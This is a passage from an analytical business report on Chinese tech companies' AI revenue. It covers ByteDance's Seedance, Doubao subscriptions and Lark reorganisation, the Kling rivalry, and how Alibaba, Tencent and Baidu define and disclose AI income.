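By November, half of Seedance's revenue came from abroad, 36Kr found. A person close to Volcano Engine told the outlet that overseas revenue had grown nearly fivefold in six months, TechNode reports. That growth started from a low base and is a poor guide to the total. If foreign customers supplied RMB200 million of RMB1 billion in revenue in May, a fivefold rise would bring overseas revenue to RMB1 billion and the total to RMB2 billion. If they supplied RMB100 million, the total would still be RMB1 billion. The first case is more plausible, because the second would mean that sales in China had fallen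 by almost half.

The overseas half of the business is also more exposed to complaints from the studios. ByteDance bought large quantities of film and television to train Seedance, according to 36Kr, but this does not resolve complaints about characters appearing in the model's output. Stricter filters would protect ByteDance but make the model less useful to some paying customers.

### What happened to Kling

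Kling is the video model of Kuaishou, Douyin's main short-video rival. Its revenue figures are firmer than Seedance's because Kuaishou is a listed company. Kling brought in more than RMB850 million in the June quarter, over three times as much as a year earlier, according to DoNews. That is about RMB283 million a month, or $500 million a year. Seedance's reported revenue of RMB1 billion in one month was about three and a half times Kling's monthly average.

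Kuaishou did not disclose Kling's revenue for the September quarter, as 凤凰网's *从狂赚45亿到巨亏近10亿，互联网巨头股价大跌76%* (2026) points out. Brokers had expected it to stay at about RMB850 million. *快手程一笑：Kling 4.0上线带动可灵AI流水提升* (罗, 2026) reports Kuaishou's chief executive as saying that Kling's gross receipts rose after version 4.0 became fully available on 15 October, but the quarter had ended by then. DoNews also credits Kling with revenue growth of nearly 90% at a business called Wanqing. 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026) describes Wanqing as a separate platform for customising and running AI models, so its growth does not show how fast Kling grew.

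A leader in this market can lose its customers quickly, as Kling did. The marketing head of a video company told 36Kr that Kling once held nearly 80% of the market. Customers left for Seedance 2.0 even though it costs nearly twice as much as Chinese models of the same generation and Kling offered discounts of 20% to 30%. On one leading video company's platform, Seedance soon replaced Kling as the most-used model, with almost 70% of requests. A large short-drama producer moved 90% of its work to Seedance. These are individual companies' accounts, but they are consistent with Kling's apparently flat revenue over the summer.

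In 2025, Kuaishou's leaders made earning money from Kling an important goal, which hurt investment in the next model, according to 36Kr. Kuaishou has since reversed course, and its research spending in the September quarter was about RMB1.5 billion higher than a year earlier, mainly because of Kling. That increase was almost twice Kling's revenue in the June quarter. Outside investors have added about $3 billion. Kling 4.0 can generate 30-second clips, as Seedance 2.5 can, and its API opened to companies worldwide on 28 October, according to 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026). Alibaba is also a threat, as its HappyHorse model led several categories of independent rankings in early April while still in closed testing.

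Seedance's largest customers could switch to rivals. Tencent is one of its three largest customers in China by both token use and revenue, 36Kr reports, and has also recently invested in Kling. Annual contracts give ByteDance some protection for now, but those signed in April 2026 expire in spring 2027, when producers such as Zhou can compare the latest models and move their budgets again.

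## Doubao subscriptions and the Lark office software

Doubao is China's most-used chatbot, but it brings in little of ByteDance's AI revenue because most of its use is free. ByteDance began charging for heavier use on 24 June 2026, five weeks before the $4 billion figure came out. It now expects companies to pay more than consumers, and it broke up Lark to help sell to businesses.

### A large audience that spends little

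The research firm QuestMobile counted 382 million monthly Doubao users in June. Alibaba's Qwen had 167 million, DeepSeek 130 million and Tencent's Yuanbao 50 million, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026). Doubao's users opened it an average of 77 times that month and spent 144 minutes in it, or less than five minutes a day, according to 钛媒体's *豆包收费背后* (2026). People spend well over an hour and a half a day on Douyin, so ByteDance has far more time to show them advertisements there.

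Before June, Doubao earned most of its money from shopping. Since March, it has recommended products from Douyin's online shop to users who clearly want to buy something, but not to those who only ask for advice. Users can order and pay inside the chat, and ByteDance takes a commission.

The Chinese outlet LatePost put Doubao's income at less than RMB1 million a day, 龙 writes in *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？*. That is at most RMB365 million a year, or 1.3% of ByteDance's $4 billion (RMB27.2 billion) in AI revenue. Doubao earned less than RMB0.08 a month per monthly user.

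### What ByteDance charges for

The paid version, Doubao Professional, has three plans. The monthly prices and allowances below come from 每日经济新闻's *豆包专业版采用三级阶梯定价方案，最高一年6000元* (2026), and the annual prices come from 杨's *豆包专业版开启灰度测试，高级版年费5088元* (2026).

| Plan | RMB per month | RMB per year | Allowance for office tasks and other advanced features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 0 | Limited |
| Standard | 68 | 688 | More than 5 times the free allowance |
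| Enhanced | 200 | 2,048 | 4 times the standard allowance |
| Premium | 500 | 5,088 | 10 times the standard allowance |

Students can get the standard plan for RMB38 a month under a six-month offer. The enhanced and premium plans both cost RMB50 for each multiple of the standard plan's usage allowance, so premium subscribers get no extra volume discount, but they do get early access to new features and the most video generation.

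Ordinary conversation, web search and questions about pictures or files remain free and unlimited. Free users can also make some images, videos, slides and spreadsheets. Subscribers get priority at busy times and can use the "office task" mode much more. In this mode, Doubao breaks a job into steps and carries them out on the user's computer, where it can sort files, fill in forms and use a web browser. Subscribers' tasks run on Doubao 2.1 Pro, while free users get a small allowance on the cheaper 2.1 Turbo.

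ByteDance is charging for the work that uses the most computing. An agent, for example, may call the model dozens of times to finish one job. The company told Caixin that costs had not forced it to charge. Even paying users can use up their allowance quickly. One blogger on the standard plan told a reporter that hers covered only a few spreadsheets before she had to wait several hours.

### How many people pay

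ByteDance had published no subscriber numbers or subscription revenue for Doubao by early December. Morgan Stanley estimated annualised revenue of between $101 million and $1.5 billion, according to 钛媒体. The bank assumed that Doubao would have 345 million to 525 million monthly users and that 0.3% to 3% of them would pay. That gives 1 million to 16 million subscribers, each paying slightly less than $100 a year, so the bank apparently expected nearly all of them to choose the cheapest plan.

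The lower end is more plausible for July, the first full month of charging. According to 虎嗅网's *字节开始跟你算账了* (2026), Chinese users are willing to pay an average of RMB48.3 a month for AI, well below the price of Doubao's cheapest ordinary plan. Many of Doubao's users are students or older people with little need for office tools. Those who do need them can try free rivals, including DeepSeek and Qwen. Baidu began charging for its chatbot in November 2023 but made it free again in April 2025. ByteDance also gave owners of its Doubao phone free use of the professional version until the end of the year, so some July users of that version were not paying.

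Kimi, a chatbot from the start-up Moonshot AI, had annualised revenue of more than $300 million in June, but over 70% came from its API. That left roughly $90 million at most for consumer subscriptions and business services combined. Doubao has a much larger audience, but many of its users came to it through Douyin and think of it as free entertainment.

It is also too early to say whether charging drove users away. 虎嗅网 reports that Doubao lost about 6.1 million users, or 1.81%, after charging began, but adds that the number needs checking. 钛媒体 dates the fall to May, when news of the plans came out but nobody had yet paid. The May date is more likely, because QuestMobile's user count reached a record in June. But June included only one week of charging, so the record doesn't show that users accepted the prices.

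### Does 90% of the revenue come from businesses?

虎嗅网 inferred from scattered reports that about 90% of the revenue comes from businesses. On the consumer side, it cites LatePost's figure of less than RMB1 million a day, which predates subscriptions. On the business side, it uses Volcano Engine's revenue target and Seedance's reported sales, neither of which ByteDance has confirmed.

The estimate also leaves out ByteDance's creative app, Jimeng, whose reported April revenue of about RMB215 million was almost a tenth of July's total. The table adds that amount to RMB30 million of shopping commission and the revenue from a guessed number of Doubao subscribers paying RMB68 each.

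| Doubao subscribers in July | Subscription revenue | Consumer share without Jimeng | Consumer share with Jimeng |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | RMB68 million | 4% | 14% |
| 3 million | RMB204 million | 10% | 20% |
| 5 million | RMB340 million | 16% | 26% |

The 90% estimate therefore holds if ByteDance left Jimeng out of the $4 billion and Doubao had fewer than about 3 million subscribers. If Jimeng is included, the business share is more likely 80% to 85%, although some of Jimeng's customers are professionals. Businesses supply most of the revenue in every row, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as "about 90%".

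### Splitting Lark between two teams

ByteDance decided to build Lark for its own staff in late 2016, after trying existing office tools. It began testing the software with other companies in China in 2018 and made Lark one of its six business units in 2021, according to 丁 (2026) in *年化收入超30亿的飞书，成了豆包和火山的“小弟”*.

ByteDance announced in an internal email on 30 July 2026 that it was splitting its Lark unit in two. Lark's product team joined Doubao's under Zhao Qi, who already ran Doubao. Lark's head, Xie Xin, now reports to Zhao instead of Liang Rubo. Lark's sales, marketing and customer-service staff joined Volcano Engine's in a new unit called the Creativity Service Platform, led by Tan Dai. The new unit sells both models and office software, according to TechNode's *ByteDance restructures AI business, merging Doubao and Feishu product teams* (2026). Lark's existing products stayed on sale,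 and some of its customers were already testing a business edition of Doubao.

Liang explained the change to staff on 6 August. He said AI was advancing faster than expected in office work, which made business customers more important, according to 财天COVER's *张一鸣罕见现身，字节要干把大的* (2026). He wants Doubao to become a main business like Douyin, large in its own right and able to help ByteDance's other products grow.

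ByteDance then combined the products themselves. On 25 August it launched Doubao Work, an office agent that works with Lark. The teams behind its programming tool, TRAE, and its agent-building platform, Coze, would also join Doubao, according to Lv's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026). Lark 8.0 followed on 15 September. It shares accounts with Doubao Work and gives the agent more context for a task, according to 财新网's *飞书上半年ARR增速创新高 字节跳动加大投资企业市场* (2026).

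### Why one sales force sells both

Before July, Lark's sales staff sold messaging and shared documents, Volcano Engine's sold models and servers, and each team had its own targets. This made sense while customers bought the products separately, but an office agent needs products from both.

If a manager asks an agent to prepare a quotation for a returning customer, the agent has to find the old contract, check that the manager is allowed to see it, fill in a new spreadsheet and send it for approval. Lark holds the documents and permissions, and Volcano Engine supplies the model and the computing. ByteDance can charge the manager's company for each employee's software and separately for heavy use of the model. A company that already keeps its documents in Lark also has a reason to choose ByteDance's agent over one that would need separate access to them.

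A single sales force can also discount one product to sell the other. 丁 reports that around the time of the reorganisation, Lark's website offered Doubao Professional and a premium version of Lark together from RMB99 per employee a month. That was 47% cheaper than buying them separately, which cost at least RMB188 (RMB68 for Doubao Professional and RMB120 for Lark).

Such bundles make AI revenue harder to measure. If ByteDance divided the RMB99 in proportion to the separate prices, it would count about RMB36 as AI revenue and RMB63 as ordinary software revenue. If it called the whole bundle an AI product, it would count all RMB99 as AI revenue, almost three times as much.

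More than 90% of Lark's new customers in the second quarter also bought its AI products, according to ByteDance. That supports the case for selling the two together, but the reorganisation didn't cause it, because it came a month after the quarter ended. ByteDance has not said how many new customers there were, how much they spent on AI products, or how many existing Lark customers have bought them. A company that bought AI products for a few employees could count as much as one that bought them for everyone.

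Getting companies to pay for more than a trial may be harder. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the business-software company AInnovation, told Yicai that Chinese companies are not yet in the habit of paying for software subscriptions. He said they buy to cut costs and improve efficiency, so an agent has to fit closely into their work. Lv reports that this requires knowledge of each industry, strong security and extensive customisation. Tan's staff would have to provide much of that.

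### What Lark earns

丁 reports, citing the business magazine Caijing, that Lark's annualised revenue passed RMB3 billion in 2025 and more than doubled year on year in the second quarter of 2026. Lark was still losing money after computing and marketing costs. 财新网 also reports record growth in the first half. These are the best figures available, but ByteDance has published no accounts for Lark.

Lark's growth rate compares the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025, when revenue was probably lower than at the end of that year. Doubling the RMB3 billion therefore would not give Lark's revenue in mid-2026. If Lark was earning RMB2 billion to RMB2.5 billion a year in mid-2025 (a guess), it was earning at least RMB4 billion to RMB5 billion a year by mid-2026.

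At RMB5 billion a year, Lark would bring in about RMB420 million a month, equal to 18% of July's large-model revenue. If Volcano Engine's model sales were only on course for their April target, they would leave roughly RMB800 million of that monthly revenue unaccounted for, and Lark would cover only about half of the gap. Even if ByteDance had counted every Lark subscription as AI revenue, it would have needed other income or higher model sales to reach $4 billion. It probably counted much less of Lark's revenue, since many customers were paying for messaging, documents and meetings.

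### Doubao Work and its rivals

New users of Doubao Work got 30 days free at launch, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches Doubao Work with Feishu integration and 30-day free access* (2026), and the offer was still open in mid-November.

Doubao Work had more than 8 million daily users by 18 November, according to ByteDance. Its RMB2 billion in annual recurring revenue from businesses is about RMB167 million a month, equivalent to 1.7 million employees paying RMB99 each. The daily users include individuals, some of them in their free month, so most of the 8 million may not have been paying.

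The growth was fast for a product less than three months old, but 第一财经's *字节、腾讯同时披露核心数据，AI办公进入实战期* (2026) attributes much of it to Lark's existing customers, so it is hard to tell how much of the revenue was new to ByteDance. For example, a company paying RMB120 per employee for Lark could have switched to a RMB99 bundle like the one offered in July. ByteDance would then have earned RMB21 less per employee, but it could have counted some or all of the RMB99 as Doubao Work revenue.

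On 6 November, ByteDance dropped the five-hour usage limit for individual Doubao subscribers and kept only the weekly one, according to 每日经济新闻's *豆包工作个人订阅取消 5 小时额度限制* (2026). Users can now finish a large job in one sitting, which the blogger on Doubao's standard plan had been unable to do.

Six days later, Doubao Work added models from rivals, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. 每日经济新闻's *豆包工作接入更多模型 并推出限时额度优惠* (2026) reports that the software shows how quickly each model uses up a subscriber's allowance and has temporarily lowered that rate for two cheaper models. The wider choice makes Doubao Work easier to sell, but it also lets customers use the software without using a Doubao model.

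Tencent and Alibaba made similar changes in the summer. In July, Tencent put another agent, QClaw, under the same management as WorkBuddy. Alibaba combined three products into QwenWork, under the chief executive of DingTalk, its workplace software. The figures below come from 第一财经 and Yicai Global.

| | Doubao Work | WorkBuddy | QwenWork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | ByteDance | Tencent | Alibaba |
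| Existing product that brings in users | Lark | WeChat | DingTalk |
| Daily users in November | Over 8 million | Over 10 million | No figure given |
| Annualised revenue | Over RMB2 billion (about $300 million), businesses only | Over $500 million | No figure given |
| Frequent users among those who mainly use the product | No figure given | 92% | 88% |

The last row comes from a survey of 1,200 office-agent users by the research firm Analysys. Of those surveyed, 55% had used WorkBuddy in the previous three months, with QwenWork and Doubao Work next. WorkBuddy therefore seems to have the most users, though Doubao Work is not far behind in daily users.

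The November reports give no prices for WorkBuddy or QwenWork, and monthly fees alone wouldn't be enough to compare them. About half of the businesses that pay for office agents pay a basic subscription plus a charge for extra use, according to iiMedia, another research firm. Revenue per daily user, a rough measure of customer spending, was about $50 a year for Tencent's WorkBuddy and $37 for Doubao Work. However, the Doubao Work figure leaves out individual subscribers, and the WorkBuddy figure is based on only seven days of sales.

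Tencent earns little revenue per token from WorkBuddy, despite heavy use. WorkBuddy processes more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or about 10 million per daily user. Its annualised revenue works out to about RMB9.3 million a day, or RMB0.09 per million tokens. Volcano Engine's combined price for coding and agent work is more than 20 times as high, at RMB1.96 per million tokens. ByteDance has not given a token count for Doubao Work, so its revenue per token is unknown.

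## What Alibaba discloses

Alibaba is listed and publishes quarterly results, so outsiders know far more about its AI revenue than about ByteDance's. But its several AI revenue figures differ greatly in size. The broadest was RMB61.0 billion in the September quarter of 2026, a pace of RMB244 billion a year. The narrowest was a little over RMB16 billion a year in August. ByteDance's RMB27.2 billion falls between the two annual figures, so any comparison depends on what each Alibaba figure includes.

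### One customer on three measures

A self-driving car maker might spend RMB35 million with Alibaba in one quarter: RMB10 million for ordinary storage and databases, RMB20 million to rent AI chips for training its own model, and RMB5 million for tokens from Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Purchase | AI Cloud and Compute Services | AI-related product revenue | Model and application services |
|---|---|---|---|
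| Storage and databases | RMB10 million | Not counted | Not counted |
| AI compute rental | RMB20 million | RMB20 million | Not counted |
| Qwen tokens | RMB5 million | RMB5 million | RMB5 million |
| Total | RMB35 million | RMB25 million | RMB5 million |

The same customer contributes seven times as much revenue to the widest measure as to the narrowest. Alibaba reports the two wider measures as quarterly sales, but gives the narrowest, model and application services, only as annualised revenue.

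Alibaba's financial year starts in April, so some headlines call the June quarter of 2026 the first quarter of its 2027 financial year.

### The whole cloud and chip business

In the June quarter, Alibaba began reporting its cloud division and T-Head, its chip designer, as a single segment called AI Cloud and Compute Services (Alibaba, 2026). The segment's revenue that quarter was RMB48.4 billion, 45% more than a year earlier. Growth sped up to 53% in the September quarter, when revenue reached RMB61.0 billion, according to 第一财经.

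Despite the segment's name, AI products brought in only 26% of its revenue in the June quarter and 29% in the September quarter. Much of the rest comes from ordinary servers, storage, databases and networking. AI increases demand for these too, because an agent that looks up a shopper's order needs a database as well as a model.

The segment also sells to the rest of Alibaba. AI-related products made up 35% of external cloud revenue in the June quarter, so external revenue must have been about RMB35.4 billion. The remaining RMB13 billion or so, over a quarter of the segment's revenue, probably came from Alibaba's own shops, apps and model labs. The estimate could be off by half a billion yuan either way because Alibaba rounds the 35%.

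Alibaba's long-term target is $100 billion in external cloud revenue in 2030. In Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the August results call, an interpreter gives the target as RMB100 billion. That must be a slip, because Alibaba's external cloud sales were already running at about RMB141 billion a year. The chief executive, Eddie Wu, repeated the dollar target on the next call, on 19 November, according to the transcript in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026).

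Revenue would have to grow a little under 50% a year to go from the June quarter's annualized pace of about $21 billion to $100 billion in 2030. External revenue grew faster than that in the September quarter, at 64%. But 凤凰网 reports that on the November call Wu lowered his forecast of cloud growth for the next financial year from 50% to between 30% and 45%, and it attributes the cut to a shortage of computing power. If growth that year is only 30%, much more of the increase would have to come in 2029 and 2030.

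### AI-related product revenue

AI-related product revenue is Alibaba's most solid AI figure because the company publishes an amount in yuan for a full quarter. It covers AI compute rental, model-as-a-service (MaaS) and AI applications. Revenue was RMB12.376 billion in the June quarter, or RMB49.5 billion ($7.3 billion) annualized.

In August, Wu expected annualised revenue from AI-related products to approach $10 billion in the following quarter, as reported in 第一财经's *阿里吴泳铭：预计下季度AI相关产品ARR将接近100亿美元* (2026). That revenue was RMB17.918 billion in the September quarter, or RMB71.7 billion annualised, according to 程's *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (2026). Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) converts the quarterly figure to $2.67 billion, which is $10.7 billion a year and above Wu's forecast.

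Revenue therefore rose 45% in three months. It also at least doubled from a year earlier, for the thirteenth quarter in a row. Some of the increase probably came from higher prices. Alibaba told investors in August that scarce computing power let it charge new customers more and raise prices when existing contracts were renewed.

When sales are growing, annualising a quarter gives a lower figure than annualising its last month. If Alibaba's AI-related sales grew steadily by 45% a quarter, September's sales would have been about 13% above the quarter's monthly average. ByteDance's one-month method would have given an annualised figure of about RMB81 billion instead of RMB71.7 billion.

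The share of cloud revenue that comes from AI is harder to follow because the revenue it is measured against has changed. It was above 20% of external revenue in the September quarter of 2025, according to Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, and 35% in the June quarter of 2026. In November, Wu put it at 49%, but of external *recurring* revenue. That excludes what Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* calls "compute equipment solutions", presumably hardware sales rather than continuing services.

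The change of base accounts for part of the jump in AI's share. External revenue from everything except AI-related products was about RMB23.0 billion in the June quarter, but RMB18.7 billion on the new base in the September quarter. Alibaba's ordinary cloud sales are unlikely to have fallen by a fifth while it was reporting strong demand, so the June figure probably included several billion yuan of equipment. If other recurring sales were flat between the two quarters, AI's share in June would have been about 40% on the new base, and the rise to 49% would be smaller than the published percentages suggest, though still large.

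### Was ByteDance's figure really the largest in July?

When ByteDance's $4 billion figure came out on 30 July, Alibaba's latest available results were for the March quarter, which it had reported in May. Alibaba said AI-related products made up 30% of its external cloud revenue that quarter.

That percentage shows that Alibaba was probably already ahead on its broad measure. A pace of $4 billion a year is RMB6.8 billion a quarter, which would be 30% of external cloud revenue of RMB22.7 billion. The June quarter's 45% growth implies that Alibaba's external cloud revenue was already above that level a year earlier, at about RMB24.4 billion in the June quarter of 2025. It was almost certainly higher by the March quarter of 2026, when it was growing by 40% a year.

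A closer estimate requires guessing external revenue for the March quarter. If it was RMB30 billion, about 15% less than in the June quarter, then AI-related revenue was RMB9 billion, or RMB36 billion ($5.3 billion) annualized.

The South China Morning Post described ByteDance's figure as the largest that any Chinese company had publicly claimed. That is therefore true only if Alibaba's compute rental is excluded. Excluding it is reasonable if ByteDance counted only model sales. But if ByteDance included its own compute rental, as EconoTimes suggested in November, its figure should be compared with Alibaba's broad measure, which was larger.

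### Model and application services

Alibaba's narrowest measure is the closest to ByteDance's large-model revenue. It includes AI applications and token sales through Bailian (Model Studio in English), the cloud platform where Alibaba hosts models.

| Results published | AI-related product revenue, annualised from the previous quarter | Model and application services, latest annualised figure |
|---|---|---|
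| May 2026 | About RMB36 billion (estimate) | Above RMB8 billion |
| August 2026 | RMB49.5 billion | Above RMB16 billion |
| November 2026 | RMB71.7 billion | No new figure in Wu's opening remarks |
| Target for end of 2026 | None | RMB30 billion |

The RMB8 billion figure from May covers only part of Alibaba's AI income, though some commentators have taken it as the total, including compute rental. AI-related revenue was running at RMB49.5 billion a year in the June quarter, which includes May, so the RMB8 billion was about 16% of the total. Wu also reported the two measures separately on the August call, giving RMB49.5 billion for compute, MaaS and applications together and RMB16 billion for "our model and application services, including MaaS".

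The August figure is best compared with the July to September quarter. On that basis, model and application services made up about 22% of AI-related revenue, up from 16% in May. The remaining RMB56 billion or so must still be mostly compute rental, although Alibaba's model sales are growing faster.

It is less clear how much of the RMB16 billion comes from tokens. Later on the August call, an executive answering questions described the whole amount as revenue from MaaS alone. Either applications brought in very little or the executive spoke imprecisely. Wu's prepared wording is the safer guide, so token sales could be well below RMB16 billion.

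Applications were beginning to earn money. The Qwen app introduced paid subscriptions in August, and Alibaba launched QwenWork at about the same time. 程 reports that Accio, an AI assistant for merchants who trade across borders, had 100,000 paying businesses in the September quarter, twice as many as in the previous quarter. Alibaba has not said whether the RMB16 billion includes Accio. At a hypothetical price of RMB1,000 a year per business, Accio would bring in RMB100 million a year, so leaving it out would make little difference.

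Alibaba also did not say on the August call which period it had annualised. If it used a single month, as ByteDance did, RMB16 billion means sales of about RMB1.3 billion that month. The year-end target would require RMB2.5 billion in December, slightly more than ByteDance says it earned in July.

Alibaba set that target when it reported its March-quarter results, according to Futu, and confirmed it in August. It looked achievable then, because going from RMB16 billion in August to RMB30 billion in December required growth of about 17% a month, and the measure had grown by about 26% a month since May. At that rate, it would reach RMB40 billion by December.

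In his opening remarks on 19 November, Wu repeated the 2030 target and gave the latest AI-related figure, but he neither updated model and application revenue nor mentioned the RMB30 billion target. That omission is a reason for caution, because companies tend to publicise targets they are about to beat. He may have preferred to cite the AI-related figure because it was larger and had just passed $10 billion for the first time. But with six weeks of the year left, the best evidence was still the figure and confirmation from August, and neither covers autumn sales.

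### Earning from other companies' models

Alibaba can earn money even when customers don't choose Qwen, because Bailian also offers models from other developers, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. When a customer picks Kimi, Alibaba can run the model on its own chips and charge for the tokens. Customers often want several models in one product because each is good at different things. For example, a retailer might use Qwen to read photographs of damaged goods and Kimi to draft the replies.

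An Alibaba executive said in August that Qwen still brings in most of Bailian's revenue, but that revenue from outside models is "not small" and gross margins on the two are very similar. That makes sense, because the main direct cost is running the chips, which depends more on a model's size than on who made it. But gross margin leaves out the cost of training, which Alibaba pays for Qwen but not for outside models such as Kimi, which Moonshot pays to train.

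The executive did not say whether Alibaba shares the revenue with the developers. Any such payments would affect how much Alibaba can report as its own sales. Suppose a customer pays RMB100 for Kimi tokens and Alibaba passes RMB40 to Moonshot. If Alibaba sells the service in its own name, it would normally report RMB100 of revenue and RMB40 of costs. If it acts only as Moonshot's agent, it would report RMB60 of revenue. The same customer spending would therefore produce two-thirds more MaaS revenue for Alibaba in the first case.

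### Why Alibaba gives Qwen away

Alibaba lets anyone download many of its Qwen models. In August, it released the weights of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. A company that has the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model on any suitable machine without paying Alibaba for tokens. This seems an odd choice for a business trying to double its model revenue in a few months.

A free model still needs expensive computers to run. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, or weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up 2,400 gigabytes, which would fill 30 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and answering questions takes additional memory. Few companies own such a system, so most would have to rent one or buy tokens from a company that has one, and Alibaba sells both.

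Alibaba also released a smaller Qwen3.8 model at the same time, with 27 billion parameters, which would fit on one of those chips. A developer can run it in an office without paying Alibaba. Alibaba benefits later if the developer's product succeeds and needs more capacity or a larger Qwen model. By then the developer knows how Qwen behaves and has built software around it, which makes Alibaba Cloud a natural choice.

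Alibaba (2026) presents this as a way to turn its models' popularity into cloud sales. By August, developers had downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times and built more than 300,000 other models from them. These figures are evidence that Qwen is popular, but they don't measure cloud sales. One developer can download the same model hundreds of times, often automatically, and then run it on a rival's servers. Alibaba's argument is plausible but unproven, because the company has not disclosed how much its cloud customers spend on running downloaded Qwen models.

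If it does work, much of the benefit will be missing from Alibaba's narrowest measure, model and application services. A company that rents chips to run its own copy of Qwen adds only to AI-related product revenue, while one that buys Qwen tokens through Bailian adds to both. A comparison limited to model sales would therefore miss some of the income Alibaba earns because of its models.

Alibaba's leaders do not all expect token sales to be its main business in the long run. One executive told investors in August that selling models through APIs was a "short-term transitional approach", but acknowledged that colleagues disagreed. The executive thinks most of the value for now lies in chips and cloud infrastructure, and that AI companies will eventually earn much more by delivering finished work, such as research and development, to clients. On this view, it is reasonable for Alibaba to give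 up some token revenue to fill its data centres.

### The new segment for models and apps

The June-quarter reorganisation also created a segment called AI Labs and Applications. It contains the laboratories that develop Alibaba's models, the consumer business behind the Qwen app, and QwenWork. Its revenue was RMB3.3 billion in the June quarter, up 16% from a year earlier, and RMB4.4 billion in the September quarter, up 51%. 凤凰网 attributes the faster growth to demand for AI agents. The segment makes heavy losses because it bears the cost of developing the models.

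The segment's revenue of RMB4.4 billion a quarter, or RMB17.7 billion a year, measures something different from the RMB16 billion for model and application services, though the two figures are close. The segment was already earning RMB2.9 billion a quarter in mid-2025, a year before the Qwen app began charging for subscriptions, so a good part of its revenue must come from older products.

The AI Labs and Applications segment probably doesn't include most of Alibaba's token sales either. In May, model and application services were bringing in revenue at a rate of RMB8 billion a year, or about RMB2 billion a quarter. If all of that belonged to the segment, everything else in it would have brought in only about RMB1.3 billion in the June quarter, and its older products would have had to shrink drastically in a year. Alibaba much more likely records token sales in the cloud segment. The executive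 who called API sales transitional also said that computing power, cloud infrastructure and AI inference (running models for users) were together in one core segment.

Alibaba's accounts divide the business differently from its management structure. In AllMind's *Q3 2026 Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings Call*, Wu groups MaaS with the Qwen models and apps under a unit called Alibaba Token Hub, separate from chips and cloud computing. Model and application services therefore probably span two segments in the accounts, with tokens in one and products such as QwenWork in the other.

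### Counting the same money twice

Combined revenue from the cloud segment and AI Labs and Applications was RMB51.8 billion in the June quarter, but outside customers paid much less than that. The Qwen app uses Alibaba Cloud's computing power to answer questions, and any charge for it cancels out in the group's accounts. Alibaba subtracted RMB18.3 billion of sales between its segments from that quarter's total. The estimate of RMB13 billion in internal cloud sales suggests that most of this was cloud computing.

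Adding the RMB16 billion from model and application services to the RMB49.5 billion from AI-related products would also be wrong. AI-related product revenue already includes MaaS, so the RMB65.5 billion total would count Bailian's token sales twice.

The same problem can arise between companies. Some of Alibaba's AI revenue comes from developers of large models, which rent its chips and also report AI revenue of their own. If a start-up sells RMB100 million of tokens and pays Alibaba RMB60 million for the computers that produce them, the two companies together report RMB160 million of AI revenue, although the model's users paid only RMB100 million.

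## What Tencent and Baidu disclose

Baidu publishes an AI revenue figure every quarter, most recently RMB13.2 billion for July to September 2026. Tencent, whose total revenue is almost seven times Baidu's, does not publish one. It uses AI heavily in advertising, games and cloud computing, but reports the income as part of those businesses.

### Tencent's accounts have no line for AI

Tencent's results announcement for the September quarter divides almost all of the company's RMB207.3 billion in revenue among three segments. Value-added services, mainly games and subscriptions, brought in RMB98.3 billion. Marketing services, or advertising, brought in RMB43.0 billion, and fintech and business services, which includes the cloud, RMB63.7 billion. Tencent counts revenue from selling tokens to companies under fintech and business services, and revenue from advertisements placed by an AI model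 under marketing services.

WorkBuddy is the only AI product with a published sales figure, at more than $500 million a year. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) points out that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, called this gross revenue and that WorkBuddy runs many models from other developers, so Tencent may have to pay them some of the money.

Tencent publishes its adjusted operating profit with and without what it calls new AI products. These are mainly its Hunyuan models (now branded Hy), the Yuanbao chatbot, the programming tool CodeBuddy, WorkBuddy, and Xiaowei, an assistant inside the messaging app Weixin. The profit was RMB68.1 billion in the September quarter and would have been RMB83.3 billion without these products. They cost Tencent RMB15.2 billion in profit, up from about RMB10.2 billion in the June quarter by 钛媒体's calculation.

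That loss doesn't show how much revenue the products brought in, since it could result from sales of RMB1 billion and costs of RMB16.2 billion, or sales of RMB10 billion and costs of RMB25.2 billion. The measure also leaves out most of what AI earns for Tencent's older businesses. If a Hunyuan model helps to sell advertisements, its development cost counts against the new AI products, but the extra sales count as advertising.

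### How AI income disappears into advertising

Companies classify revenue by what the customer bought. Suppose a shoe shop pays Tencent RMB2 each time someone clicks on its advertisement. Tencent shows the advertisement a million times and earns RMB20,000 from 10,000 clicks. It then installs a better model for predicting who wants shoes, and the next million showings bring 12,000 clicks and RMB24,000. Tencent earns RMB4,000 more because of the model, but counts it as advertising revenue because the shop bought clicks.

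The cost of Tencent's AI is easier to see. Its gross margin on advertising fell from 57% in the June quarter to 52% in the September quarter, which the company attributed to the cost of running AI and to content for its new short-drama service. It did not say how much each contributed.

Tencent's advertising revenue grew 17% in the last quarter of 2025, then 20%, 22% and 19% in the first three quarters of 2026, according to 卫夕指北. Tencent attributes part of this growth to AI. Tencent (2025) had already said AI was helping with ad targeting, game engagement, coding, and the production of games and videos.

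However, Tencent's short-video service, Video Accounts, also showed over 50% more advertisements in the September quarter than a year earlier, because people watched more videos and Tencent put more advertisements among them. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, told investors that advertising would have grown more slowly without short dramas. AI contributed to the dramas' advertising income too, since Tencent's software for automatically inserting advertisements supported about 80% of it. The dramas, the extra advertising space and the AI all contribute to the revenue from those advertisements.

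Tencent's advertising revenue was RMB6.8 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025. If AI caused a quarter of the increase, it added RMB1.7 billion in three months. AI's true share of the increase could be half or double that, and Tencent has not published the data needed to determine it.

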